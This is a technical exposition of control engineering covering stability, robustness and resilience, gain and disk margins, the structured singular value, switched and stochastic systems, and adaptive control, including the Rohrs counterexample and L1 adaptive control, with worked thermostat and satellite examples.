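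Without any of this information, the system resolved an average of 0.71 faults per remedy. Adding only the dependencies or only the seriousness raised this to 0.72, but adding both raised it to 0.86. By the formula for *I*, the interaction is 0.86 − 0.72 − 0.72 + 0.71 = 0.13, so nearly all of the improvement came from the combination. An engineer who tested each piece of information separately would have seen little reason to keep either. Adding the duration of the remedies lowered the figure to 0.79 but cut needless component relaunches from 0.59 to 0.07 per run. None of the settings significantly shortened the longest interruption, which stayed at about five seconds.

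Wiedholz and colleagues also compared their method with others on a simulated underwater robot whose problems arrive one after another. In the standard version, the water turns murky and thrusters fail, and they found no significant difference between the methods. The extended version adds a low battery. In that version, their robot took 83 seconds on average to find a pipeline, against 93 seconds for a method called ROSA (2025). That advantage is uncertain because they removed seven unusually slow runs from their own data but took ROSA's averages from its published results.

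The experiment with three simultaneous faults shows that a robot can resolve several known problems at once, but it is not evidence of new failure modes. Most of the faults were harmful on their own, and the researchers designed the test so that each fault had a remedy on the list. The method also requires designers to describe every symptom in advance. In the survey by Hezavehi and colleagues, over 70% of participants believed that engineers can build self-adaptive systems that cope with unanticipated change. Wiedholz and colleagues leave part of that problem, handling faults with no listed remedy, to future work.

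## Stability, robustness and resilience

The robot had remedies only for the faults its designers had listed. Coping with other faults requires resilience, which the National Research Council named alongside stability and robustness as a criterion for judging adaptive and non-deterministic systems. The council also asked for tools to assess the trade-offs among such criteria. Assessing those trade-offs first requires distinguishing the criteria from one another.

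### Three thermostats

A stable thermostat may not be robust, and a robust one may not be resilient. Robustness concerns how a system handles deviations within a stated set, and resilience concerns how it handles deviations outside that set, so the designer has to state the set before assessing either.

Suppose the thermostat's designer states that *b*, the temperature change per kilowatt in five minutes, may be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. The requirement is still to reduce a four-degree error to below one degree within half an hour.

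| Thermostat | Stable at *b* = 0.5? | Robust for *b* from 0.25 to 1? | Recovers at *b* = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain fixed at 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Gain fixed at 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gain of 1, halved whenever the error changes sign and grows | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A gain of 3 fails when *b* is 1, as it did earlier with the door closed. With a gain of 1, the thermostat meets the requirement throughout the stated range, taking at most 25 minutes. If the owner moves it into a small storeroom where *b* is 3, the error doubles at every step. The last thermostat also doubles the error at first, from one degree to two degrees in the opposite direction. It then halves its gain, and the error shrinks to one degree and then half a degree.

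### What stability means

The usual exact definition comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Let *x* be the system's state, measured so that *x* = 0 is the target. The target is stable if for every distance *R* > 0 there is a distance *r* > 0 such that

|*x*(0)| < *r* implies |*x*(*t*)| < *R* at every later time *t*.

A stable system stays within any chosen distance of its target, provided it starts close enough. It is *asymptotically* stable if *x*(*t*) also approaches zero.

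A system can converge without being stable. An aircraft that the slightest gust threw far off course would be unstable even if it always returned. Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, criticised an earlier proof of asymptotic stability for showing only that the state converges.

Engineers often prove stability without calculating every path. They look for a Lyapunov function *V*, a kind of energy that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system runs. For the thermostat, *V* = *e*² works. Each step multiplies *V* by (1 − *bK*)², so *V* falls from any starting temperature whenever *bK* lies between 0 and 2.

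Lyapunov's definition covers a single disturbance, while bounded-input bounded-output (BIBO) stability covers disturbances that continue. A system is BIBO stable if any limit on the size of its input also puts a limit on the size of its output. If a draught shifts the room's temperature by up to 0.2 degrees at each step, and the thermostat halves the error each time, the resulting error never exceeds 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 degrees. If the thermostat removes only a tenth of the error at each step, the limit is two degrees. Both loops are stable, but only the first is guaranteed to keep the room within a degree of the target.

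A system can meet one definition of stability and not the other. In the simplified room, whose walls lose no heat, the error stays constant when the unit is switched off. This satisfies Lyapunov's definition, but the system is not BIBO stable, because a steady draught of 0.1 degrees per step would eventually push the error past any limit. Conversely, a system can be BIBO stable while an internal quantity grows without limit, if that quantity doesn't affect the output.

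### Gain, phase and delay margins

Margins measure how close a stable loop is to instability. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, define the gain margins as two limits, *g*_L < 1 and *g*_U > 1. The loop stays stable if its gain is multiplied by any factor between them, but stops being stable at either limit, unless that limit is zero or infinity. For the thermostat with a gain of 1 in the normal room, the limits are 0 and 4.

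A regular oscillation that passes through a feedback loop comes back later, and engineers express this phase shift as an angle, with 360° for a full cycle. If the shift is large enough, feedback that should oppose an error reinforces it. The phase margin is the largest extra shift, in either direction, that the loop can undergo before it becomes unstable. The delay margin is a similar limit, expressed as a time.

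One example from Seiler and colleagues has a gain margin of 3.6 and a phase margin of 29.1° at 1.78 radians per second. Converting the angle to radians and dividing by the frequency gives a delay margin of about 0.29 seconds. A flight computer that added a third of a second of delay would destabilise this loop even if every command were correct.

A larger margin can reduce performance. Lowering the thermostat's gain from 1 to 0.4 raises the upper gain margin from 4 to 10, but the room then takes 35 minutes to warm up, longer than the required half hour.

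Each of these margins assumes that everything else in the loop matches the model. The thermostat, for example, may have an old gain of 3 and may also act on readings that are five minutes old.

| Gain | Age of reading | Long-run change in the swings at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current | Shrink by 50% |
| 3 | Current | Shrink by 50% |
| 1 | Five minutes | Shrink by 29% |
| 3 | Five minutes | Grow by 22% |

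With a gain of 1, the loop would remain stable even with readings ten minutes old. Increasing either the gain or the delay reduces the loop's margin for the other, although both margins look comfortable.

Real equipment does differ from its model in gain and phase at the same time. Seiler and colleagues show measurements from many hard disk drives that match a simple design model at low frequencies but differ from it in both at higher frequencies. They also construct a loop with a phase margin of 45° and gain margins of 0.2 and 2.1. These margins meet typical requirements, which they give as 45° and a factor of about two in gain, but a small simultaneous change in gain and phase makes the loop unstable.

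They call this loop an extreme example and think the problem seldom arose when engineers designed simple controllers with graphs. They are more concerned about automated design, because a computer that searches a large family of controllers may improve both margins while making the loop more sensitive to combined errors.

### The spinning satellite

Systems with several control channels can have a much larger hidden weakness. The control theorist John Doyle illustrated this with a simplified spinning satellite, whose controller has to stop unwanted rotation about two axes. Because of the spin, rotation about one axis produces rotation about the other, and the controller's commands cancel this coupling.

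Suppose the two actuators are slightly too strong or too weak, with relative gain errors *d*₁ and *d*₂. A value of 0.1 means 10% too strong. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the unwanted rotation rates, then

rate of change of *x*₁ = −(1 + *d*₁)*x*₁ − 10*d*₁*x*₂

rate of change of *x*₂ = 10*d*₂*x*₁ − (1 + *d*₂)*x*₂.

With no errors, the rotations are uncoupled and each dies out separately. If only *d*₁ is nonzero, *x*₂ affects *x*₁ but *x*₁ does not affect *x*₂, so *x*₂ dies out by itself and *x*₁ follows. If both errors are present, each rotation drives the other, which creates a feedback loop that neither error could create alone. When the errors have opposite signs, this loop reinforces the rotation.

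The characteristic polynomial, whose roots give the rates at which disturbances grow or decay, is

*s*² + (2 + *d*₁ + *d*₂)*s* + 1 + *d*₁ + *d*₂ + 101*d*₁*d*₂.

A system with a polynomial of this form is stable exactly when the coefficient of *s* and the constant term are both positive. If either error is zero, the system is stable for any value of the other above −1. The term 101*d*₁*d*₂ is nonzero only when both errors are nonzero.

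| *d*₁ | *d*₂ | Constant term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | Stable |
| 0 | −0.1 | 0.9 | Stable |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.21 | Stable |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.81 | Stable |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.01 | Unstable: doubles in about 140 seconds |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −3.04 | Unstable: doubles in about 0.7 seconds |

Adding the separate effects of +0.1 and −0.1 gives a predicted constant term of 1, but the interaction, as defined in the previous section, is −1.01. This is a new failure mode, and tests with both actuators 10% too strong and then both 10% too weak would also miss it.

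Checking stability margins one channel at a time can fail to reveal how little simultaneous variation a system tolerates. For a satellite, Seiler and colleagues calculate that each channel alone has lower and upper gain margins of zero and infinity and a phase margin of 90°. When both channels can vary independently, the satellite tolerates only gains between 0.905 and 1.105 times their intended values. If the two measured outputs can also contain errors, the tolerance falls to about 5% either way.

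The satellite is unusually sensitive because its coupling is strong. If the number 10 in the equations were 1, opposite errors would have to exceed about 70% to cause instability. In an aircraft pitch controller that Seiler and colleagues also analyse, the loop tolerates gain factors from 0.442 to 2.263 when the gain varies at only one point. If the gains at three points vary independently, the range narrows to 0.648 to 1.544, which is still substantial.

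### A measure for simultaneous errors

Doyle introduced the structured singular value, written μ, in 1982 to deal with several errors at once. The engineer separates the loop into the errors, collected in a matrix Δ, and everything else, described by a matrix *M*. "Structured" means that Δ has entries only where the real system can have errors. For separate errors in separate channels, Δ has the errors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The definition is

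μ(*M*) = 1 ÷ (size of the smallest Δ for which det(*I* − *M*Δ) = 0).

Here the size of Δ is the size of its largest single error, and *I* is the identity matrix. The determinant reaches zero when the errors put the loop on the edge of instability. μ is zero if no set of errors can do this. A large μ means small errors can combine to destabilise the system.

Both *M* and μ depend on frequency. If the engineer scales the errors so that none exceeds 1, then the loop is robustly stable when μ stays below 1 at every frequency. On the scale that Seiler and colleagues use, where each error may alter both gain and phase, the satellite's peak μ is 0.5 for an error in either input channel alone and about 10 for errors in both.

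Calculating μ exactly takes a lot of computation. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) cites proofs from the 1990s that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most experts expect that none exists. Researchers therefore calculate upper and lower bounds instead. An upper bound below 1 guarantees stability, while a lower bound above 1 shows that some permitted combination of errors causes instability. If the lower bound is 0.9 and the upper bound is 1.2, the bounds don't establish whether the system stays stable under all permitted errors.

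For small problems the bounds can be exact. According to *Five-Full-Block Structured Singular Values of Real Matrices Equal Their Upper Bounds* (2020), the standard upper bound equals μ for up to three blocks of complex-valued errors, and for up to five if *M* contains only real numbers. But there are infinitely many frequencies to check. In practice, according to *dkpy* (2025), which describes a software package for such calculations, engineers check the upper bound on a grid of frequencies. They could miss a narrow peak between two grid points.

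μ finds the bad combination in the satellite without anyone having to guess it. But it covers only errors that someone has put in Δ, and the standard test assumes a linear system whose rules stay fixed. Stability proofs for adaptive controllers, which the next section covers, need other tools.

### Switching between stable systems

Many controllers have several modes, such as one for cruising and one for landing. *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) describes a switched system as a family of subsystems and a rule for switching between them. Such a system can be unstable even if every subsystem is stable.

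In a simple invented example, an aircraft can have an error in height and an error in speed, each measured in suitable units. In one step, mode A removes any existing height error and turns the speed error into a height error twice as large. Mode B does the same with height and speed swapped. Either mode alone removes every error within two steps. But if the aircraft starts with only a height error of 1 and alternates between B and A, the error doubles at each step, becoming a speed error of 2, then a height error of 4, then a speed error of 8.

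Each mode moves the system away from equilibrium before bringing it back, and the switching always interrupts the mode before the system starts to return. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, explain this in terms of energy, which frequent switching adds faster than the subsystems can absorb it. They add that careful switching can also produce a stable system from unstable subsystems.

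The fixed-gain thermostat can't fail in this way because its state is a single number, and repeatedly multiplying a number by factors smaller than 1 in size always shrinks it, whatever their order. With two or more state variables, the order can matter. Lin and Antsaklis show that any switching between stable linear subsystems is safe if applying any two of them in either order gives the same result.

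Switching is also safe if a single Lyapunov function decreases in every mode. Engineers usually look for a quadratic function because computers can search for one efficiently. Failing to find one does not show that switching is unsafe, since Lin and Antsaklis give a pair of modes that is stable under any switching but has no common quadratic function. Branicky's method allows each mode its own Lyapunov function, which must be lower each time the system enters that mode than when it last left it. The aircraft example does not meet this condition, because the errors are larger every time a mode returns.

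The simplest remedy is a *dwell time*, a minimum period between switches. Suppose each mode can at first enlarge an error by a factor of up to *c* but then shrinks it at a rate *λ*, so after time *t* the error is at most *c* × e^(−*λt*) times its original size. Switching cannot cause instability if the dwell time exceeds (ln *c*) ÷ *λ*. With *c* = 4 and *λ* = 0.1 per second, this is about 14 seconds.

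Hespanha and Morse prove in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* that a system switching among stable linear systems remains stable if it switches slowly enough on average, even if some switches come close together. For an average dwell time *τ*, the system may switch at most *N*₀ + *t* ÷ *τ* times in a period of length *t*, where *N*₀ allows for a short burst. With *N*₀ = 3 and *τ* = 15 seconds, a controller could switch up to seven times in a minute.

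Lin and Antsaklis note that staying in a mode too long can also cause instability if a sensor failure has made that mode unstable. A controller that must hold its mode for 14 seconds might switch too late if a fault does its damage in five. The same problem arises when a safety system switches to a backup controller.

### Stability under randomness

For a system with random behaviour, "the error goes to zero" can mean several things. Suppose an error *x* starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. In a typical long run, each factor occurs in about half the steps. One step of each kind multiplies the error by 0.75, so the error shrinks by about 13% per step. It goes to zero with probability 1, which is called *almost-sure* stability.

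The average error over many runs, however, stays at 1 forever, because the mean of the two factors is 1. The mean of their squares is (2.25 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 1.25, so the mean square error grows by 25% per step. *Mean-square stability* requires the mean square error to go to zero, so this system is not mean-square stable.

After 100 steps, the median error is less than a millionth, but the mean squared error is about five billion because the error becomes enormous in a few runs. Only about one run in 300 has an error above its starting value by then.

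A safety requirement usually concerns neither the distant future nor an average. If a structure breaks at ten times the starting error, what matters is whether the error *ever* gets that far. Because the average stays at 1, one can calculate that between 1 in 15 and 1 in 10 runs do. Those runs later go to zero as well, but by then the structure has broken. For such a limit *L*, the requirement should therefore have the form

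P(|*x*(*t*)| exceeds *L* at any time during the mission) ≤ *p*,

with stated values for the limit, the length of the mission and the acceptable probability *p*. Mean-square stability is more useful than almost-sure stability when damage rises with the square of the error, and it limits how often large errors can occur at any one moment. It still doesn't replace a calculation for the whole mission.

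Randomness can also produce a new failure mode. Suppose the error starts at zero and a random disturbance adds or subtracts up to 0.1 at each step. If the multiplier were fixed at its typical value of 0.87, the error could never exceed about 0.8. If the multiplier varied but there were no disturbance, the error would stay at zero. With both a varying multiplier and a disturbance, the error eventually exceeds any limit, however large. In the long run, making the limit ten times larger makes the error only about ten times less likely to exceed it at a given moment, whereas under a normal distribution the probability would fall vastly more.

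### Measuring and certifying resilience

A measurable definition of resilience needs a measure of service, such as the share of flights an air traffic system handles on time. One can then call a system resilient to a given deviation if service never falls below a floor *Q* and returns to an acceptable level within a time *T*. Earthquake engineers also use the area between normal and actual service over time, which combines the depth of a loss with its duration.

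The floor matters as much as the recovery time. If *b* jumps to 10, the thermostat that halves its gain turns an error of one degree into −9, then 36, then −54 degrees before the swings shrink. A real unit would reach full power before the swings got this large. The error is back below one degree after 30 minutes, so this would count as a success under a definition based on recovery time alone.

One objection is that nobody can certify resilience to unlisted events, because a test needs a particular event. Once that event is listed, the designer can include it in the stated set, and the test then measures robustness. On this view, "certified resilience" is either robustness or a claim without evidence.

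The best reply to the objection is to list effects instead of causes. An engineer may not foresee why an aircraft would roll 60° to one side, but can still test whether the controller recovers from that position and from every other position within a stated range. The same approach works for the loss of any one sensor, whether ice, lightning or a software error disabled it. This is formally a kind of robustness, as the objection holds, but it covers many causes that the designer never considered.

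Surprise tests can add some evidence. If an independent team invents 300 events at random and the system recovers from all of them, we can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1% of the events this team would invent. This bound does not apply to real events, which may differ from anything the team would think of.

A regulator can certify that a system recovers from a stated range of conditions within a time limit and without performance falling below a set minimum, but cannot certify that it is resilient to everything. Certification is most limited when an event changes the controlled system itself, such as when an aircraft loses part of a wing, because the controller may have recovered from every tested position only with the wing intact.

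## Adaptive control: learning inside a feedback loop

Losing part of a wing changes an aircraft's dynamics, so controller gains that suited the intact aircraft may no longer suit it. In adaptive control, the controller retunes itself for such changes while it runs. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) trace the field to autopilot design in the 1950s in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, because high-performance aircraft flew in too wide a range of conditions for constant gains. An early method, the MIT rule of 1958, adjusted each gain in the direction that reduced the squared error at that moment. Enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the gain could make the method unstable, so researchers began to design adaptive laws around Lyapunov functions instead.

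### The simplest adaptive law

Consider a plant with a single state *x*, which should be zero. Let *x*′ stand for its rate of change:

*x*′ = *ax* + *u*.

Here *u* is the control and *a* is a constant that the designer doesn't know. If *a* is positive, *x* runs away from zero when nothing controls it. The controller applies *u* = −*kx*, which turns the loop into *x*′ = (*a* − *k*)*x*. Any gain *k* above *a* makes the error shrink. Because the designer can't work out in advance how large *k* must be, the controller raises it for as long as there is an error:

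*k*′ = *γx*².

The positive number *γ* sets the speed of adaptation. To prove that this works, let *k** be any number larger than *a*. The controller never uses *k**, which appears only in the proof. The Lyapunov function is

*V* = *x*²/2 + (*k* − *k**)²/(2*γ*).

1. *V* is never negative. Its first term measures the error and its second the distance between *k* and *k**.
2. Its rate of change is *V*′ = *xx*′ + (*k* − *k**)*k*′/*γ*.
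3. Substituting the two equations gives *V*′ = (*a* − *k*)*x*² + (*k* − *k**)*x*² = −(*k** − *a*)*x*².
4. Because *k** is larger than *a*, *V* never rises, so *x* and *k* both stay bounded.
5. *V* cannot fall by more than its starting value, so *x*² added up over all time is finite. Since *x* changes at a bounded rate, it can't keep returning to some fixed size without making that total infinite. It therefore goes to zero.
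6. The gain rises by *γ* times the same total, so it settles at a finite value.

One can also calculate the final gain, because (*k* − *a*)² + *γx*² stays constant. With *a* = 1, *γ* = 1, a starting gain of 0 and a starting error of 1, the error first grows to 1.4 and then vanishes, while the gain settles at 2.4. This final gain is not an estimate of *a*, because a larger starting error would have made it larger.

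The proof relies on these assumptions:

- **Known structure.** The plant has one state, *a* is constant, and a positive *u* pushes *x* upward. If someone had wired the actuator backwards, every rise in the gain would make the error grow faster.
- **No disturbance.** Nothing else pushes *x*, and the sensor is exact.
- **No unmodelled dynamics.** The control acts at once, without lags or vibrations that the model leaves out.

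### Removing the assumptions

Suppose a steady push *d* acts on the plant, so that *x*′ = *ax* + *u* + *d*. Once *k* exceeds *a*, the error settles near *d*/(*k* − *a*) instead of zero. The gain then rises at a rate of *γd*²/(*k* − *a*)², so it grows without limit, roughly as the cube root of time. Sensor noise also makes the gain drift upward, because the law squares each reading, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. In the ideal plant this drift does no harm, since every gain above *a* is stable and the rising gain even reduces the error.

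Now remove the push and let the command pass through two lags, each with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. For a fixed gain and *a* = 1, the characteristic polynomial is

0.01*s*³ + 0.19*s*² + 0.8*s* + *k* − 1.

A cubic with positive coefficients is stable when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the two outer ones. Here that requires the gain *k* to stay below 16.2. From the same starting point as before, the gain settles just under 3, so the system stays stable despite the lags. A starting error of 10 would drive the gain past 16.2 in about 0.14 seconds, before much of the control had passed through the lags, and this law cannot lower the gain.

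| Steady push | Lags | Gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Settles at 2.4 | Goes to zero |
| 1 | None | Rises without limit | Shrinks slowly |
| None | Two of 0.1 s | Settles just under 3 | Goes to zero |
| 1 | Two of 0.1 s | Passes 16.2 after about 20 minutes | Oscillates and grows |

If the starting error is small, this is a new failure mode in the sense defined earlier. A smaller push only delays the failure; with a push of 0.1, the gain takes about 32 hours to reach the limit. There is little warning, because the steady error keeps falling as the gain rises and is about 0.07 when the oscillation begins.

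Early in the run, the gain could still rise more than fivefold before the loop became unstable, but the adaptive law itself then raises the gain by that much. In *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System and Application*, a thesis that revisits the X-15 research aircraft lost in 1967, Dydek (2007) notes that ordinary gain and phase margins apply only once the parameters have settled.

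### The Rohrs counterexample

In 1982 four engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed that the same combination could destabilise adaptive laws whose stability others had recently proved. The corrected and final form of their example appears in Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The designer believes that the plant is 2/(*s* + 1), which means *y*′ = −*y* + 2*u* for an output *y*. The real plant is

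2/(*s* + 1) × 229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229).

The second factor looks harmless because it passes slow signals almost unchanged, with a delay of about 0.13 seconds, and its transients die out much faster than those of the first factor.

The controller is meant to make the output follow a reference model, *y*ₘ′ = −3*y*ₘ + 3*r*, where *r* is the command. It applies *u* = *k*ᵣ*r* − *ky*, where *y* is the measured output, *k*ᵣ is the command gain and *k* is the feedback gain. The gains change at the rates *k*ᵣ′ = −*er* and *k*′ = *ey*, where *e* = *y* − *y*ₘ. Without the second factor, *k*ᵣ = 1.5 and *k* = 1 would match the model exactly.

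For a fixed feedback gain, the real loop has the characteristic polynomial

(*s* + 1)(*s*² + 30*s* + 229) + 458*k* = *s*³ + 31*s*² + 259*s* + 229 + 458*k*.

The loop is stable, by the rule for cubics, when 31 × 259 exceeds 229 + 458*k*, so *k* must stay below 7,800/458, or about 17.0. At that limit the loop oscillates at √259 ≈ 16.1 radians per second, or about two and a half cycles per second. The plant delays a signal of this frequency by half a cycle, so a correction arrives with the wrong sign. With the designer's simplified plant, the loop is stable for any positive *k*.

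Rohrs and colleagues started every simulation well inside the stable region, with *k* = 0.65 and *k*ᵣ = 1.14. They added the disturbance to the output.

| Command *r* | Disturbance | Result | Plotted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1*t* | None | Unstable | 20 s |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8*t* | None | No instability | 20 s |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1*t* | Unstable | 72 s |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8*t* | Output seems to settle, feedback gain drifts, then unstable | 560 s |
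| 0 | 3 (constant) | Output settles for a long time, then unstable | 1,120 s |
| 2 | 0.1 sin 8*t*, with a different neglected factor | Unstable | 560 s |

The last run replaced the neglected factor with 100/(*s*² + 8*s* + 100), which oscillates more readily. With the same first factor, the limit on *k* falls to about 4.4. The smaller disturbance makes the gain drift more slowly, but the gain has less far to drift before it reaches the limit.

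The run with a zero command follows the scalar law again. The model's output is zero, so *e* equals the measured output *y* and the feedback gain follows *k*′ = *y*². A constant disturbance of 3 leaves a measured output of 3/(1 + 2*k*), which implies that *k* passes 17 after about 800 seconds, consistent with the plotted run. Rohrs and colleagues likewise found that the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance that remains at the output.

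### Drift, excitation and bursting

*Parameter drift* is the slow movement of adaptive parameters away from useful values. It arises because the controller adjusts each parameter by multiplying the error by another signal and adding up the product over time. If the error contains *A* sin *ωt* and the other signal contains *B* sin(*ωt* + *φ*), their product averages ½*AB* cos *φ*. Unless that average is zero, the parameter drifts at a constant average rate for as long as the oscillation lasts. Rohrs and colleagues call this an infinite gain, because a bounded error can produce an unbounded change in the parameters.

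At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's phase lag is 180°, which reverses the sign of the oscillation. Adaptation strengthens the control at this frequency, so the error grows and speeds up the adaptation. At 8 radians per second the lag is only 133°, and the error doesn't grow in this way, but a persistent disturbance at that frequency still makes the gains drift until the loop is unstable.

Under a constant command, the gains can drift easily because many pairs give the right steady output. In the counterexample, the output equals the command whenever *k*ᵣ = *k* + 0.5. Both (1.5, 1) and (17.5, 17) satisfy this, but the second pair is on the edge of instability. In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, the Swedish control engineer Karl Johan Åström attributed the trouble to the constant command, which allows the controller to determine only one parameter. When the controller has two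 to adjust, disturbances can push them along a curve.

The remedy is *persistent excitation*, meaning signals that vary enough, and go on varying, to distinguish the parameters. Let *w* be the list of signals that the adjustable gains multiply. They are persistently exciting if there are a period *T* and a number *α* > 0 such that

∫ (*c*·*w*)² d*t* ≥ *α*

over every period of length *T* and for every direction *c* of unit length. With a constant command, *y* ends up equal to *r*. The direction that raises *k*ᵣ and *k* equally then has no effect on the control, and the integral is zero. A sinusoidal command gives *r* and *y* different sizes and timing, which is enough to fix two parameters.

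The command's frequency matters too, because the command at 16.1 radians per second was exciting by the usual measure but caused the instability. Åström required a command of sufficiently low frequency, large enough to outweigh the destabilising signals. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that excitation can help, but warned that the unmodelled dynamics or disturbance it lets a system tolerate "may be extremely small". Excitation is also a practical burden, because someone has to shake the aircraft or process deliberately. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this conflict to the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum, whose theory of dual control (1960) requires a controller both to probe the plant and to act cautiously.

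When adaptive parameters can move in both directions, weak excitation can lead to *bursting*. The parameters drift during a quiet period until the loop starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides enough excitation to bring the parameters back to sensible values, the loop settles, and the drift begins again. An operator would see long periods of good control interrupted by sudden disturbances with no obvious cause. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) describes a bursting scenario that applies to a wide class of estimation algorithms, and derives from it a lower bound on their worst-case performance.

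### What the counterexample condemned

The first version, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982), made the broadest claim, that engineers could not confidently use any of the algorithms it considered because instability would probably result. An earlier version of the 1985 paper (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) corrected simulation errors that other researchers had found, but still held that the existing algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives to other methods of control". The 1985 paper limited the conclusion to algorithms as published, and accepted their use where a stable backup controller or another "safety net" was available.

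Åström thought the infinite-gain argument did not capture the whole problem. He suggested that, besides exciting the system, a controller could monitor its own signals and stop adapting when they carried too little information. He called this the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data". The two sides soon moved closer, and Rohrs, Stein and Åström (1985) wrote *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* together.

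In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, but also says practitioners have good reason to distrust the technology. In the later *Historical, generic and current challenges of adaptive control*, Anderson and Dehghani list bursting and the counterexample among difficulties that engineers now understand and can mitigate.

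I think the counterexample justifies the narrower conclusion. Every real plant has unmodelled dynamics and disturbances, so we can learn little about practice from a proof that excludes both, and Rohrs and colleagues were right to insist on this. But their simulations tested laws with nothing to stop the drift, so they can't show that a law with such a safeguard would fail.

### Repairs and their prices

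Annaswamy and Fradkov divide the repairs into those that keep the adaptive law and rely on excitation, and those that change the law. The main changes are easy to compare in the scalar loop with two lags, where the gain must stay below 16.2. The numbers below assume *a* = *γ* = 1.

| Change | Adaptive law | Gain with a push of 1 | Gain with a push of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *k*′ = *x*² | Passes 16.2 in 20 min | Passes 16.2 in 5 min |
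| Dead zone | *k*′ = *x*² only while \|*x*\| > 0.1 | Stops at 11 | Passes 16.2 |
| Leakage | *k*′ = *x*² − 0.001*k* | Settles at 10.7 | Passes 16.2 |
| Projection | *k*′ = *x*² until *k* = 12 | Stops at 12 | Stops at 12 |
| Normalisation | *k*′ = *x*²/(1 + *x*²) | Passes 16.2 in 20 min | Passes 16.2 in 5 min |

A dead zone switches adaptation off when the error is small enough that a disturbance could have caused it. The designer has to know how large disturbances can be, and must accept an error of up to the width of the zone. If the zone is too narrow, drift continues, as it does here when the push doubles, and if it is too wide, the controller ignores errors it could have removed. Researchers are still working on the method. *Estimated optimality and robustness of nonlinear adaptive control systems under bounded disturbances* (2025) cites a dead-zone design for non-linear plants from the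 same year.

Leakage, also called sigma-modification, continually pulls the gain back toward zero. It doesn't require an exact limit on the disturbance, but it still fails if the disturbance is large enough. When nothing disturbs the loop, though, the error vanishes and the gain leaks away until it falls below 1, where the plant is unstable again. In the version without lags, starting from an error of 1 as before, the error practically disappears, then jumps to 0.7 in a burst after about 35 minutes. Later bursts are smaller, and the error eventually settles at about 0.03 instead of zero. In a real loop, noise would keep the error from becoming so small, so the first burst would come sooner and be weaker.

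Projection keeps the parameters inside a range chosen in advance. Of the changes in the table, only projection holds the gain below the limit for both pushes, but the designer must know a range that is both sufficient and safe. If each lag were 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1, the limit would fall to 6.4, so a cap of 12 would not help. If damage raised *a* above 12, no permitted gain would stabilise the plant. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a smooth form of projection to make the controller robust to unmodelled dynamics. Their result covers linear plants that have constant parameters and states the controller can measure.

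Normalisation limits the speed of adaptation. In the table it does nothing against slow drift, because dividing by 1 + *x*² has little effect when the error is small. It does stop the starting error of 10 from driving the gain past its limit. But it also slows adaptation when the plant is most unstable. If *a* were 5, the original law without lags would let a starting error of 1 grow to about 5. The normalised law would need at least five seconds to raise the gain to 5, and in that time the error would grow more than 250,000-fold. Engineers therefore combine normalisation with other repairs.

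### L1 adaptive control

In all of these designs, it is difficult to choose how fast the controller should adapt. Naira Hovakimyan, an engineer at the University of Illinois and a proponent of L1 adaptive control, says that fast adaptation made earlier designs oscillate at high frequencies and tolerate less delay. The L1 method estimates the unknown part of the plant very quickly, but passes the resulting control signal through a low-pass filter so that only its slower components reach the plant. She says this decouples adaptation from robustness.

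A sufficient condition for stability is that the largest uncertainty the designer allows for, multiplied by a measure of what the filter removes, is less than 1. This measure, the L1 norm, gives the method its name and adds up the absolute size of a system's response to a brief pulse. When the condition holds, Hovakimyan's theory limits how far the system can depart from a known reference system. Faster adaptation tightens this limit without reducing the tolerated delay to zero.

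Critics object that the filter does the work and the adaptation adds little. The scalar plant shows why. Suppose that we want *x*′ = −*x*, and write the plant as *x*′ = −*x* + *u* + *h*, where *h* is the unknown part. Very fast adaptation makes the estimate of *h* practically equal to *x*′ + *x* − *u*. A filter of speed *ω* then gives

*u*′ = −*ω*(*h* + *u*) = −*ω*(*x*′ + *x*), and therefore *u* = −*ω*(*x* + ∫*x* d*t*),

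apart from a constant. This is an ordinary controller with fixed gains, of a type that engineers used long before adaptive control. With *a* = 1 and two lags of 0.1 seconds, it is stable only if *ω* lies between about 1.3 and 12.3. The designer must still know enough about the plant to choose *ω*. On the other hand, a fixed linear limit is useful for certification, because ordinary margins apply to it.

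Flight tests show that the method can work in difficult conditions. In 2010 NASA flew a 5.5% scale model of a transport aircraft with an L1 controller. Hovakimyan reports that at an angle of attack of 18°, beyond the stall, all three attempts to keep control failed when the pilot's stick moved the control surfaces directly, while the L1 controller reached and held that angle twice. In landing tests with the aircraft's natural stability reduced to zero, the L1 controller improved the pilot's rating from 10 (uncontrollable) to 5. But both comparisons were with direct stick control, so they show the combined benefit of feedback and adaptation. A well-designed fixed controller might have provided much of that benefit.

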